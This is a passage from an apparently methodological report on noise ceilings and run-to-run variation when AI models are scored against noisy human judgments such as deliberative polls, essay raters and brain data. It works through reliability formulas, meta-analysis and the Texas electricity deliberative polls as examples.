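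No other strategy does better. If the model approves the answer with probability *q*, its expected agreement is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1. A model that imitates the runs by approving the answer at random 80% of the time agrees with them only 68% of the time, which is also how often two runs agree with each other. So when the score is based on matching verdicts, a model that always chooses the more likely verdict scores higher than the random imitator, even though the imitator reproduces the runs' behaviour more faithfully.

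Most evaluations contain many questions, each with its own probability *p* of a yes. The expected agreement between two runs is the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)² over the questions. The ceiling is the average of whichever is larger, *p* or 1 − *p*.

This means that the agreement between runs doesn't fully determine the ceiling. Suppose two polls agree on 75% of questions. One possibility is that half the questions always get the same verdict and the other half are coin tosses. A perfect model would then be right on all the settled questions and half of the others, so the ceiling would also be 75%. Another possibility is that every question is equally uncertain, in which case the ceiling is about 85%. If A is the expected agreement between two runs, the ceiling lies somewhere in this range:

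A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For the poll of 100 questions at the start of the report, this puts the ceiling between 75% and 85%, if the 75% is a good estimate of how often two polls agree. The model's 70% is below that range. If two polls agreed 95% of the time, the range would be narrower, from 95% to about 97%.

Repetition also helps here. For the chatbot answer, using the majority verdict of three independent runs raises the ceiling from 80% to 90%, by the same calculation as for the majority of three raters earlier.

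Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, has its own ceiling. Suppose half the questions have a 0.8 probability of a yes and the other half have a 0.2 probability. Chance agreement is 50%, so two runs have a kappa of (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36, and a perfect model has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.60. The ceiling here is again the square root of the kappa between runs. But if every question had a 0.8 probability of a yes, both kappas would be 0. The perfect model would answer yes to everything, and its 80% agreement would be no better than chance.

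For scores on a scale, such as essay marks, researchers often use *weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Uto showed that the ceiling for a common version of it is approximately √r if the model's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores. In a simulation, two fictional raters marked 1,000 essays from 0 to 10, with random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their weighted kappa with each other was 0.48. According to the formula, a perfect model would reach 0.81 against their average, and it reached 0.80.

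### Leaving one participant out

Neuroscientists face much the same problem when they test computational models of the brain. They may show people a set of pictures, measure how much the brain's responses to each pair differ, and check whether a model produces a similar pattern of differences. Brain scans are noisy, so even the correct model would not match the measured pattern perfectly.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, grade a model by its average correlation with individual participants, and they estimate the noise ceiling by putting two bounds around it:

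- **Upper bound:** Researchers average the data from all the participants and correlate each participant with this average. The result is too high, because each participant's own noise is part of the average.
- **Lower bound:** Researchers correlate each participant with the average of the others. The result is too low, because an average of a limited number of people still contains noise, which the true model would not.

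The method also works with runs in place of participants. The table gives the bounds it would produce on average in the running example with a large number of questions.

| Number of runs | Lower bound | Actual ceiling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With two runs, the lower bound is just the correlation between them. The bounds close in on 0.80 as the number of runs grows.

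*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* uses a noise ceiling in nearly this way. Its ceiling is the average similarity between the brain data from one recording session and the mean of the other sessions, so each comparison leaves out a session rather than a person.

Nili and colleagues advise researchers to look for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they advise getting better measurements, because the current data can't reveal the model's remaining faults.

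Reaching the lower bound does not show that a model is perfect. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, mark models as falling short when they score significantly below the lower bound. A perfect model is unlikely to fail this criterion, but a flawed one can pass. With two runs in the example, a model that scores 0.70 is above the lower bound of 0.64, although a perfect model would score 0.80.

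Some researchers show the ceiling next to the raw scores instead of dividing by it. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, for example, shows the ceiling's lower bound on its graphs. Readers can then see both how well a model did and how much room it had to improve.

### Three bars for a model to clear

A claim that an AI system agrees with people "as well as humans do" may refer to any of three levels of agreement. The lowest is how well one person agrees with another. The next is how well one person agrees with the group's consensus. The highest is how well a perfect model would agree with that consensus, which is still somewhat noisy. If r₁ is the reliability of one person and r₂ is the reliability of the consensus, the three levels are approximately r₁, √(r₁ × r₂) and √r₂.

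The table compares them in the speaking study and two others. The figures on word meanings come from *SCRIBE* and are for words without context, with eight raters for each item. The essay figures are weighted kappas, averaged over six traits, from Uto's analysis of essays by English learners, with two raters for each essay. The other figures are correlations.

| | Speaking | Word meanings | Essays |
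|---|---|---|---|
| One person against another | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| One person against the consensus | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Perfect model against the consensus | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| AI system against the consensus | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

(*SCRIBE* doesn't report how well one person agrees with the consensus, so the 0.58 comes from the formula.)

The essay-marking system is a language model called BERT that the researcher trained on marked essays. Whether it passes depends on the choice of bar. Its score of 0.54 is higher than the agreement between two human markers but lower than the estimated agreement of one marker with the average of two. On a somewhat different selection of the essays, a stronger system scored 0.69, which is above both bars but well below the ceiling of 0.82.

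The speaking system scored 0.82, better than 81% of the individual raters but well short of 0.99. The raters averaged 0.62, with a median of 0.73 and a top score of 0.88. The average of 0.62 is not a limit on what a model can achieve against the consensus, although the paper's title refers to beating the "single-human ceiling".

People call one rater's agreement with the consensus a ceiling because it is almost the same as the highest correlation expected when researchers grade a model against one rater at a time. That maximum is √r₁, which is √0.37 or 0.61 in the speaking study. The two figures are close because a consensus of 80 people is nearly free of noise and so acts much like a perfect model. *Mapping and modeling the semantic space of math concepts* uses the term in this way. It correlates each participant's answers with the average of the others, squares each correlation and calls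 the mean of the squares a noise ceiling. This is a sensible target for predicting individuals, but a model graded against the group average can exceed it.

*SCRIBE* uses the higher bar. Its model's correlation of 0.73 is 80% of the ceiling of 0.92. When the researchers put the words into sentences, the reliability of single raters fell from 0.40 to between 0.24 and 0.27, and the ceiling fell to 0.85 or 0.86. The model's raw correlations also fell to between 0.64 and 0.69, which is 75% to 81% of those ceilings. Some of this drop therefore came from noisier human ratings.

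A corrected score of 1 would mean that the model predicted the stable average of all such raters perfectly. The paper describes this as human-level agreement, which is misleading because, by the formula, a single rater would have a corrected score of only about 0.63 for the words without context (0.58 / 0.92), while the model had 0.80.

### When the correction fails

**Correlated errors** can make the noise ceiling look higher than it is. Suppose the two polls in the running example used the same briefing booklet, and the booklet's influence accounts for 16 of the 36 units of noise variance. The polls now have 64 + 16 = 80 units in common, so they correlate at 0.80, and the ceiling appears to be √0.80, or 0.89. But if the aim is to predict the average over all suitable booklets, a perfect model will still reach only 0.80. A model that scores 0.60 would have a corrected value of 0.67 instead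 of 0.75, so the researchers would underrate it. Uto gives the same warning about essay markers who share a bias.

Brown raised an objection of this kind in 1910, arguing that errors of measurement are not really random. In 1913 he reported an experiment to support this. Spearman replied that his formula applied only to accidental errors. If the errors were linked, for instance because a person was ill during both tests, he thought the investigator should design a better experiment. Kelley likewise advised against estimating reliability by giving people the same test twice, because they would remember their answers. Inviting the same participants back for a second deliberative poll would have a similar drawback.

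The model's errors can also correlate with the noise in the run. If its developers trained it on the published results of the poll they use to grade it, it may have learned the noise along with the stable results. A model that memorised the results would correlate perfectly with that poll, even though the ceiling is 0.80. The ceiling applies only to models that have no information about the noise.

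**A narrow range of questions.** Reliability depends on how much the stable results differ between questions, as well as on how noisy the process is. An old handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group of people. The same test should have a reliability of 0.87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation.

In the running example, the organisers might keep only the questions on which opinion is closely divided. If the stable variance falls from 64 to 16 and the noise variance stays at 36, the reliability drops to 16 / 52 = 0.31 and the ceiling to 0.55. If they instead added enough one-sided questions to raise the stable variance to 256, the ceiling would be 0.94, even though the process would be just as noisy.

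Using the reliability from one study to correct scores in another is therefore risky. A process that proved reliable on a broad set of questions may be much less reliable on a benchmark of only hard moral dilemmas. A model's corrected score may also change with the questions, because a model that can tell popular policies from unpopular ones may be unable to rank closely contested ones.

Estimating reliability from too few questions leaves the ceiling uncertain. Suppose two runs of only 20 questions correlate at 0.64. The usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.28 to 0.84, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.92. A model's score of 0.60, even if exact, could then have a corrected value anywhere from 0.65 to 1.14. Estimating reliability well takes enough questions and, preferably, more than two runs.

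Researchers can also correct a score using the wrong reliability. The speaking system's score of 0.82 was computed against the average of 80 raters, so the relevant reliability is 0.98 and the corrected score is 0.83. Mistakenly using a single rater's reliability of 0.37, whose square root is 0.61, would give 0.82 / 0.61 = 1.34.

Spearman's correction for attenuation can give correlations above 1, as Pearson objected, but this doesn't make the formula wrong. Spearman answered that such values could arise from sampling error, and recommended setting them to 1. A perfect model's observed correlation will be above the expected ceiling about half the time, so some corrected values above 1 are normal when models are very good. A value far above 1 is more worrying, because the reliability estimate may be too low or the model may have learned the noise.

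Reducing these values to 1 removes this warning. It also biases average scores over several tests downward, because it trims overestimates but not underestimates. In the example with 20 questions, reporting the whole range from 0.65 to 1.14 would be more informative, because it shows that the data can't distinguish a mediocre model from a perfect one.

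## Estimating variation from repeated runs

To calculate a noise ceiling, researchers need to know how much results vary between runs. Most organisers hold only one run, so the only measure of uncertainty they can easily publish is that run's standard error, which usually understates the variation between runs.

### What the standard error misses

Suppose a deliberative poll finds that average support for a policy rose by 0.9 on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.15. That standard error is calculated from the differences between participants. Everyone heard the same experts, so if one of them was unusually persuasive, most people moved in the same direction and the differences between them changed little. But another run with a less persuasive expert might have found a much smaller shift. The standard error would also not reflect the effect of a slanted briefing booklet or a dramatic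 news story that weekend.

The usual standard error formula only partly captures the effects of moderators and group dynamics. People in the same small group hear the same discussion, so their answers are not fully independent. If groups have 15 members and the shifts of any two members of a group correlate at only 0.05, the variance of the mean is 1.7 times what the formula gives (1 + 14 × 0.05), and the correct standard error is about 30% larger.

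Physicists have a similar problem, even though the constants they measure should be the same in every laboratory. The spread of 14 recent measurements of the gravitational constant was about five times what their standard errors implied, according to figures in *The Statistics of Replication* (Hedges, 2019). The excess must come from errors that the laboratories' calculations missed, such as imperfect adjustments for location. Hedges quotes two physicists who thought it would have been safer to double the published uncertainties for physical constants.

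### The random-effects model

*Meta-analysis* is a set of methods for combining the results of separate studies, and it works equally well for repeated polls. Its *random-effects model* treats the result of run *i* as a sum:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

- μ is the average result over all the runs that organisers might have held.
- uᵢ is the effect of everything particular to this run except who was sampled, such as its moderators and booklet. Its variance is the between-run variance, τ² (tau squared).
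- eᵢ is sampling error. Its variance, σ², is the square of the standard error.

The *true shift* in run i is μ + uᵢ, the shift it would show with the same experts and materials but an unlimited number of participants.

Suppose five polls on the same policy find shifts of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.15.

1. The mean is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.34. Dividing by 4 gives an observed variance of 0.085.
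3. Sampling error accounts for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this. The remainder is the between-run variance, so τ² = 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625, and τ is 0.25 points.
4. The share of the observed variance that sampling error can't explain is called I². Here I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 0.0625 / 0.085, or about 74%.

The subtraction in step 3 is this simple only because the standard errors are equal. When they differ, software gives more weight to the more precise runs. If the subtraction gives a negative number, researchers normally set τ² to zero.

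The standard error of the mean is √(0.085 / 5) = 0.13, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the average shift runs from about 0.14 to 0.86. The average is therefore clearly positive. But somebody planning a sixth poll needs a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true shift in a new run is likely to fall:

mean ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the mean²)

The multiplier *t* comes from a table and is larger when there are fewer runs. It depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. A cautious version of the formula sets the degrees of freedom at two fewer than the number of runs. With three degrees of freedom, *t* is 3.18, so the interval is 0.5 ± 3.18 × √(0.0625 + 0.017), or about −0.4 to 1.4. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's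 medical reviews, uses one fewer than the number of runs, which gives −0.3 to 1.3. Both intervals include negative values, so a new run could move opinion the other way.

Much of that width comes from having only five runs. If the average were exactly 0.5 and τ exactly 0.25, 95% of runs would have true shifts between 0.01 and 0.99, and the chance of a reversal would be about 2%. Allowing for uncertainty about both numbers raises that chance to about 9%. The measured shift in a new poll would also contain sampling error, which widens the interval to about −0.5 to 1.5.

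Leaving out τ² gives a much narrower range. Treating the five polls as five measurements of one true shift gives a confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.63, but two of the five results are so far outside that range that their own confidence intervals don't include its midpoint, 0.5. This mistake is common in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* describes 31 Cochrane reviews that did not use a random-effects model, 26 of which had potentially moderate or large variation between studies.

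I² is easy to misread because it depends on the size of the runs. *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) points out that tripling every sample can raise I² from 25% to 50% without changing τ. In the five-poll example, tripling the number of participants would raise it from 74% to 89%. A high I² may mean only that the runs were large, so τ is the better guide to how far apart their results are likely to be.

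### Two or three runs

Running a deliberative poll five times would be unusual, though there are exceptions, such as a series in Texas. The table shows how much less a researcher would learn about τ from the first two or three polls in the example than from all five. The last row assumes 20 polls with the same observed variance as those five.

| Polls | Estimate of τ | 95% confidence interval for τ |
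|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 to 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.40 |

With two polls, the upper limit is larger than the ten-point scale. The estimate also depends heavily on which two polls the organisers held. The polls with results of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a τ of 0.55, while those with results of 0.4 and 0.5 would give zero.

An estimate of zero is weak evidence that runs don't vary. If τ is really 0.25, two polls like these will give an estimate of zero 39% of the time, three polls 23% and five polls 10%. Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013), in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, compared simulations with 57,397 medical meta-analyses and concluded that real variation had often gone undetected, especially in the smallest ones. Conversely, Olsson-Collentine and colleagues note that when studies don't truly vary, 40–50%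 of meta-analyses with four or more studies will produce an estimate above zero.

Standard confidence intervals don't solve this problem. For the average shift in the first two polls, the *t* multiplier of 12.7 gives an interval from −2.5 to 3.8, which is too wide to be useful. The ordinary multiplier of 1.96 gives 0.16 to 1.14, which is probably too narrow. Deeks and colleagues advise researchers with two or three studies to compare both methods, and recommend prediction intervals only with about five or more studies.

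Even then the intervals may be too narrow. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) reports simulations in which the most widely used prediction interval sometimes contained the true effect in a new study less often than it should. Its formula treats a single estimate of τ² as exact. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) describes a method that instead draws many plausible values of τ², simulates a new study for each and takes the range of the simulated results.

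Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to check whether a conclusion still holds if the variation is moderate or large. Researchers could do the same for a noise ceiling. Suppose the stable results of a poll have a variance of 0.15 across its questions, and the standard error σ on each question is 0.15. The noise variance is σ² + τ², so a perfect model's ceiling is √(0.15 / (0.15 + σ² + τ²)). The ceiling is 0.93 if τ is zero, 0.80 if τ is 0.25, and 0.60 if τ is 0.5. A model that scores 0.60 might therefore be far below the ceiling or already at it, depending on τ.

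Two runs can give a usable estimate of reliability when they include many questions, because each question gives its own comparison between the runs. But 50 questions provide less information than 50 independent comparisons. A persuasive expert on energy, for example, may shift the answers to every question about energy.

### Asking whether a result replicated

Researchers often judge a replication by whether both studies were *statistically significant*, meaning that each found an effect larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. In the five-poll example, a shift is significant if it is larger than about 0.29. The polls that found shifts of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore count as a successful replication, even though they differ by more than sampling error would usually produce. The polls that found 0.4 and 0.1 count as a failed replication because only the first is significant, but sampling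 error could easily explain the difference between them.

The test can also fail when nothing has changed. A study's *power* is its probability of finding a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers often regard 80% as adequate. Hedges calculates that two studies of the same effect, each with 80% power, will both be significant or both non-significant only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each had 10% power, their results would match 82% of the time, mostly because both had missed the effect.

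One project repeated 100 psychology studies once each. According to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. The drop could reflect false or exaggerated original findings, low power in the replications, or real differences between the studies. A count of significant results isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

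It is better to compare the sizes of the effects. With two runs, researchers can calculate:

Q = (difference between the results)² / (sum of their squared standard errors)

Sampling error alone would produce a Q above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Q is 0.25 / 0.045 = 5.6 for the shifts of 0.9 and 0.4, and 2.0 for the shifts of 0.4 and 0.1.

*More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* (Hedges and Schauer, 2019) shows that this test also has low power, because the difference between two results is more uncertain than either result. If the original study had 80% power and the replication is the same size, the test has at most a 51% chance of detecting that a real effect has vanished. The original would have needed 98% power to raise that chance to 80%. Running many replications and comparing their average with the original doesn't remove the limit, because the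 original is still as imprecise. Estimating τ from all the runs together makes better use of them.

Exact agreement is also a stricter standard than most sciences use. Hedges describes conventions for how much variation researchers may ignore. τ² can be up to a quarter of the sampling variance in high-energy physics, a third in personnel psychology and two-thirds in medicine. In the five-poll example, τ² is 2.8 times the sampling variance, which exceeds all three limits. These conventions share a weakness with I², however, because the ratio rises with sample size even if τ² stays the same.

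### Generalizability theory

τ² combines the effects of moderators, booklets and everything else that differs between runs. An organiser who wants to reduce it needs to know which of them matters most. *Generalizability theory* splits the variance by source. It calls each source of variation, such as moderators or dates, a *facet*, and estimates the facets' separate contributions from a design that varies them independently.

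For example, organisers could prepare two booklets and hire two teams of moderators, then hold a poll with each combination, using a new random sample each time. Suppose the four shifts are:

| | Moderator team X | Moderator team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Booklet B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The averages for the two booklets are 0.8 and 0.2, a variance of 0.18. Each average combines two polls, and each poll has a standard error of 0.15, so sampling error accounts for about 0.0225 / 2 = 0.011 of this variance, leaving about 0.17 due to the booklets. The averages for the two teams are 0.6 and 0.4, and the same calculation leaves only about 0.01 due to the moderators, so in this example the choice of booklet matters far more than the choice of moderators.

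If team X had always used booklet A and team Y had always used booklet B, nobody could tell whether the team or the booklet had caused the difference. Crossing teams with booklets also shows whether they interact, as they would if booklet A were persuasive only with team X. To include dates, the organisers could hold all four polls in spring and again in autumn. This would still give only two booklets, two teams and two dates, so the estimate for each factor would be as uncertain as an estimate of τ² from two runs. Such a pilot can show that booklets probably matter more than moderators, but not exactly how much more.

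Researchers also have to decide what to generalise over. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares human and AI marking of essays by 30 people. It treats the markers and the writing tasks as samples from larger pools, because other markers and tasks would have done just as well. But it holds the two types of writing task fixed, because every version of the test will contain both. Similarly, a poll's organisers might count the choice of moderators as noise but hold the government booklet fixed, because they would always use the same one.

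The first stage, a *G study*, estimates the variances. The second, a *D study*, uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. In the previous section's example, the stable variance was 64 and the noise variance was 36, of which the booklet accounted for 16. Suppose a G study finds that the remaining 20 consists of 9 from the sampling of participants, 6 from moderators and group dynamics, and 5 from the date.

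| Design | Noise variance | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original poll | 36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Twice as many participants | 31.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Four times as many participants | 29.3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Two booklets, each for half the groups | 28 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Four booklets, each for a quarter of the groups | 24 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Writing a second booklet would help slightly more than recruiting four times as many people. A company could use the same kind of calculation to decide how many raters to hire per item.

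*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the method to evaluations in which AI models are the judges. It recommends a small pilot that varies everything likely to change in real use. In its applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. The choice of judge was most often the largest factor, and repeating the same judgment mattered much less. Trying new AI judges and prompts requires some extra computation, whereas trying a new set of moderators or experts requires another event.

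### Cheaper substitutes

Because new runs are expensive, researchers often estimate noise from a single one. The usual methods are:

- **Bootstrap:** A computer draws a new sample at random from the run's own participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and measures the spread.
- **Split halves:** Researchers divide the participants into two random halves, correlate the halves' results across questions, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full sample.
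- **Retesting:** Researchers interview the same participants again some weeks later.
- **Comparing small groups:** Researchers measure how much the results of the discussion groups differ. With random assignment to groups, differences beyond chance must come from the moderators or the discussions.

Anything held constant in a comparison appears to be part of the stable result. The next table shows the average estimate each method would give in the running example, where the true ceiling is 0.80.

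| Method | Sources of noise it detects | Apparent reliability | Apparent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting the same people | Date | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Bootstrap or split halves, by person | Participants | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrap or split halves, by small group | Participants, moderators and group dynamics | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| New run with the same booklet | All except the booklet | 0.80 | 0.89 |
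| New run with a new booklet | All | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The first poll in the five-poll example shows how misleading a bootstrap can be. Resampling its participants would give a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.2 for the shift, but the other four polls averaged 0.4, which is outside that range. Resampling could not have revealed this because everyone in the first poll had the same experts and booklet.

Resampling whole groups instead of individuals costs nothing extra and captures the effect of moderators. Organisers can also randomise more within a single event. For instance, they could give different groups different booklets to learn how much the booklet matters without paying for a second poll, although everyone would still hear the same experts on the same weekend.

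Retesting gives the most favourable estimate in the table, but to accept it we must assume that people's answers change only because of the date. In practice, participants' indecision lowers the correlation between their earlier and later answers, and their memory of the earlier answers raises it.

Medical panels that meet in parallel after reading the same literature review are equivalent to new runs with the same booklet.

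### Many Labs and many analysts

Psychologists have repeated studies on a scale that no organiser of deliberative polls has attempted. In the first Many Labs project, 36 research groups each repeated the same 13 studies. *Psychology, replication & beyond* reports that 77% of the findings replicated and that, in most cases, results varied little or moderately between groups. In *Many labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each finding was tested in about half of the samples, using procedures that other researchers had reviewed in advance.

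Klein and colleagues measured effects by *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated by the usual significance test, and the median effect was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Effects varied significantly between samples for 11 findings, but τ, the estimated standard deviation of the true effect across samples, exceeded 0.20 for only one. A finding that failed to replicate in one sample usually failed in the others too.

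Researchers disagree about how much the samples really differed. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found no evidence that Many Labs studies with identical designs vary beyond sampling error. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues examined 68 meta-analyses from 13 projects of this kind and found no significant variation in 71% of them, but the projects had on average only a 43% chance of detecting small variation. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* likewise finds that Many Labs 2 had little power to detect differences between cultures. Large variation between samples seems unlikely for most of these effects, but small variation could have gone undetected.

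These projects deliberately kept the materials the same, so they can't show what would have happened with different materials. *Under my umbrella* notes that direct replications tend to give estimates at the low end of the variation that researchers might observe. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compares these projects with projects that varied other things. It expresses variation as *H*, the factor by which a study's standard error must grow to allow for that variation. In the five-poll example, *H* is √(0.085 / 0.0225), or about 1.9.

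| What varied | Number of estimates | Median H |
|---|---|---|
| Population sampled | 70 | 1.08 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 |
| Analysis of the data | 5 | 4.08 |

The estimates for design come from only two papers. In one, researchers tested whether competition affects moral behaviour using 45 different experiments, to which they randomly assigned participants. H, like I², rises with sample size, but the contrast between populations and designs also appears in τ, which does not. Where Holzmeister and colleagues could express τ in units of Cohen's d, its median was 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs.

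Two deliberative polls that follow the same handbook would differ less than two experiments designed by separate teams, so H for polls may well be lower than 3.36. But new polls often need new booklets and experts, and the Many Labs projects had no equivalent of these, so the low variation in those projects is not good evidence that a deliberative poll would give the same result again.

In a *many-analysts study*, several researchers independently analyse the same data to answer the same question. The largest, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the data to at least five analysts per study, with 457 analysts and 504 analyses in total. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d, and 57% were within 0.20. The conclusions were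 more stable. Analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an unclear one 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. But all of a study's analysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies.

Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results. Conclusions held up better for experiments than for observational studies. The analysts had seen the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published answer, although some may have wanted to find something new. Critics of earlier many-analysts studies have argued that vague research questions exaggerated the disagreement, since analysts may have been answering slightly different questions.

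Reference processes leave room for similar choices. After a poll, someone decides how to weight the sample and what to do about participants who left early. After a citizens' jury, someone turns its written recommendations into answers that a model can match. Organisers can measure this part of the noise without another run by giving the same records to several independent analysts and comparing the answer keys they produce.

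## Deliberative polls and citizens' juries run more than once

Organisers almost never repeat a deliberative poll or a citizens' jury on the same questions, because sponsors usually want an answer rather than a measure of how much it would vary. The closest to replications are a series of polls about electricity in Texas and a few pairs of juries in England. Discussion groups within single events and forums held in several cities or countries provide weaker evidence.

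### The Texas electricity polls

In the 1990s, the Texas Public Utility Commission required electricity companies to consider customers' preferences when planning future supply. Most customers had barely thought about power stations, so between May 1996 and October 1998 eight companies each held a deliberative poll in their own service area. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) treats the series as a test of whether such polls give repeatable results.

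Each company interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 randomly chosen people by telephone, and between 170 and 232 of them attended the event, where they met in discussion groups of 12 to 20. A committee of consumer groups, environmentalists, large industrial users and others put together each booklet.

Luskin and colleagues worried most that an unusually eloquent expert might determine a poll's result. The Texas series is helpful here because the experts changed so much from poll to poll. Of the 231 who appeared, 141 took part in only one poll and nobody took part in all eight. The first poll also filled a whole weekend, while the others were shorter.

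Luskin and colleagues call the findings "remarkably similar", but some of their evidence is weak. The share of questions on which answers changed significantly ranged from 32% to 52%, which they consider a narrow range. However, two polls could each show changes on half their questions without having a single changed question in common. The range is also much wider for policy opinions alone, from 21% of questions in El Paso to 71% in Corpus Christi. (A computer theft may have made the El Paso data unreliable. The next lowest figure is 26%.)

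The first three polls (Central Power and Light, West Texas Utilities and Southwestern Electric Power) offer a better test because their questionnaires were nearly the same. On five factual questions common to all three, the share of correct answers rose by 20, 29 and 20 percentage points. No policy question showed a significant rise in one poll and a significant fall in another.

That last test is easy to pass. On the importance of maintaining environmental quality, Central's participants moved up 0.25 points on a ten-point scale and West Texas's moved down 0.23. Neither change was quite significant, so this doesn't count as a reversal. But the difference between the two changes gives a Q of about 6.6, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. With about 40 shared questions and three pairs of polls, one difference of this size could still be a coincidence.

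The sizes of the shifts are more informative. Luskin and colleagues combined related questions into indices, ten of which are available for all three polls. The table gives the change in each index on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Support for, or importance of | Central | West Texas | Southwestern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building fossil-fuel plants | +18 | +9 | +6 |
| Importing power from elsewhere | +7 | +25 | +15 |
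| Competition between companies | −5 | −8 | −20 |
| Economic growth | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Local jobs and tax revenue | −3 | −3 | −8 |
| Using electricity more efficiently | +14 | +11 | +15 |
| Limiting environmental damage | +6 | +3 | +4 |
| Meeting everyone's basic needs | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Keeping costs low | +1 | −7 | −7 |
| Renewable energy | −5 | −3 | −7 |

Eight of the ten indices moved in the same direction in all three polls. The paper doesn't give correlations between the polls, but, newly calculated from its table, they are 0.66 for Central and West Texas, 0.80 for Central and Southwestern, and 0.89 for West Texas and Southwestern. The average is 0.78. If that were the true reliability, a perfect model's expected correlation with the shifts in one poll would be √0.78, or about 0.88.

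These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only ten indices. The usual 95% confidence interval for the lowest runs from 0.06 to 0.91, and for the highest from 0.59 to 0.97. Dropping just one index, importing power, would raise the correlation between Central and West Texas from 0.66 to 0.89.

The correlations also depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. If the competition index had measured opposition instead of support, its three shifts would have been positive and the correlations would have changed. Calculating the correlations with shifts measured from zero instead of from their mean avoids this problem and gives similar results (0.70, 0.71 and 0.85).

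### Similar before, less similar after

The same table in the paper gives each poll's average scores on the ten indices before and after deliberation. Before deliberation, the three samples' scores were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 for every pair of polls and a typical gap of 2 points between two polls. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.68, 0.82 and 0.92, and the typical gap was 6 points. The correlations and typical gaps are also new calculations.

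Importing power is the clearest example. All three polls started at 30 out of 100, but they finished at 37, 55 and 44. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the largest gap, the 18 points between 37 and 55. The standard error of that gap would be less than 5 points even if opinions had been as widely spread as the scale allows.

Deliberation therefore moved opinion in broadly the same direction in all three polls but by different amounts, so their results ended up further apart than they began. An ordinary opinion poll on these questions would have been much more repeatable, at least in the short run. Repeatability alone doesn't justify using an ordinary poll as the standard, since people may give repeatable answers to questions they have hardly considered. But a researcher who estimated the noise in a deliberative poll from the interviews held before deliberation would greatly underestimate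 it.

The results may have diverged because the experts, booklets and discussions differed. The populations may also have reacted differently to the same arguments, perhaps because imported power made more sense in one area than in another. Both causes count as noise if researchers want to know what Texans in general would think. But if they want to know what one company's customers would think, differences between populations are not noise, and the correlations understate how well a second poll of the same customers would have matched the first.

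Other features of the series could make the polls look more repeatable than they are. The same organisers ran all eight, and 90 of the experts appeared more than once. All the polls also shared some possible biases:

- Participants answered first by telephone and later on paper. Luskin and colleagues think the effect of this is minor, but if it changed people's answers, it would have done so in every poll.
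- None of the polls had a control group. Luskin and colleagues argue that there was no major news about electricity at the time that could have changed people's minds.
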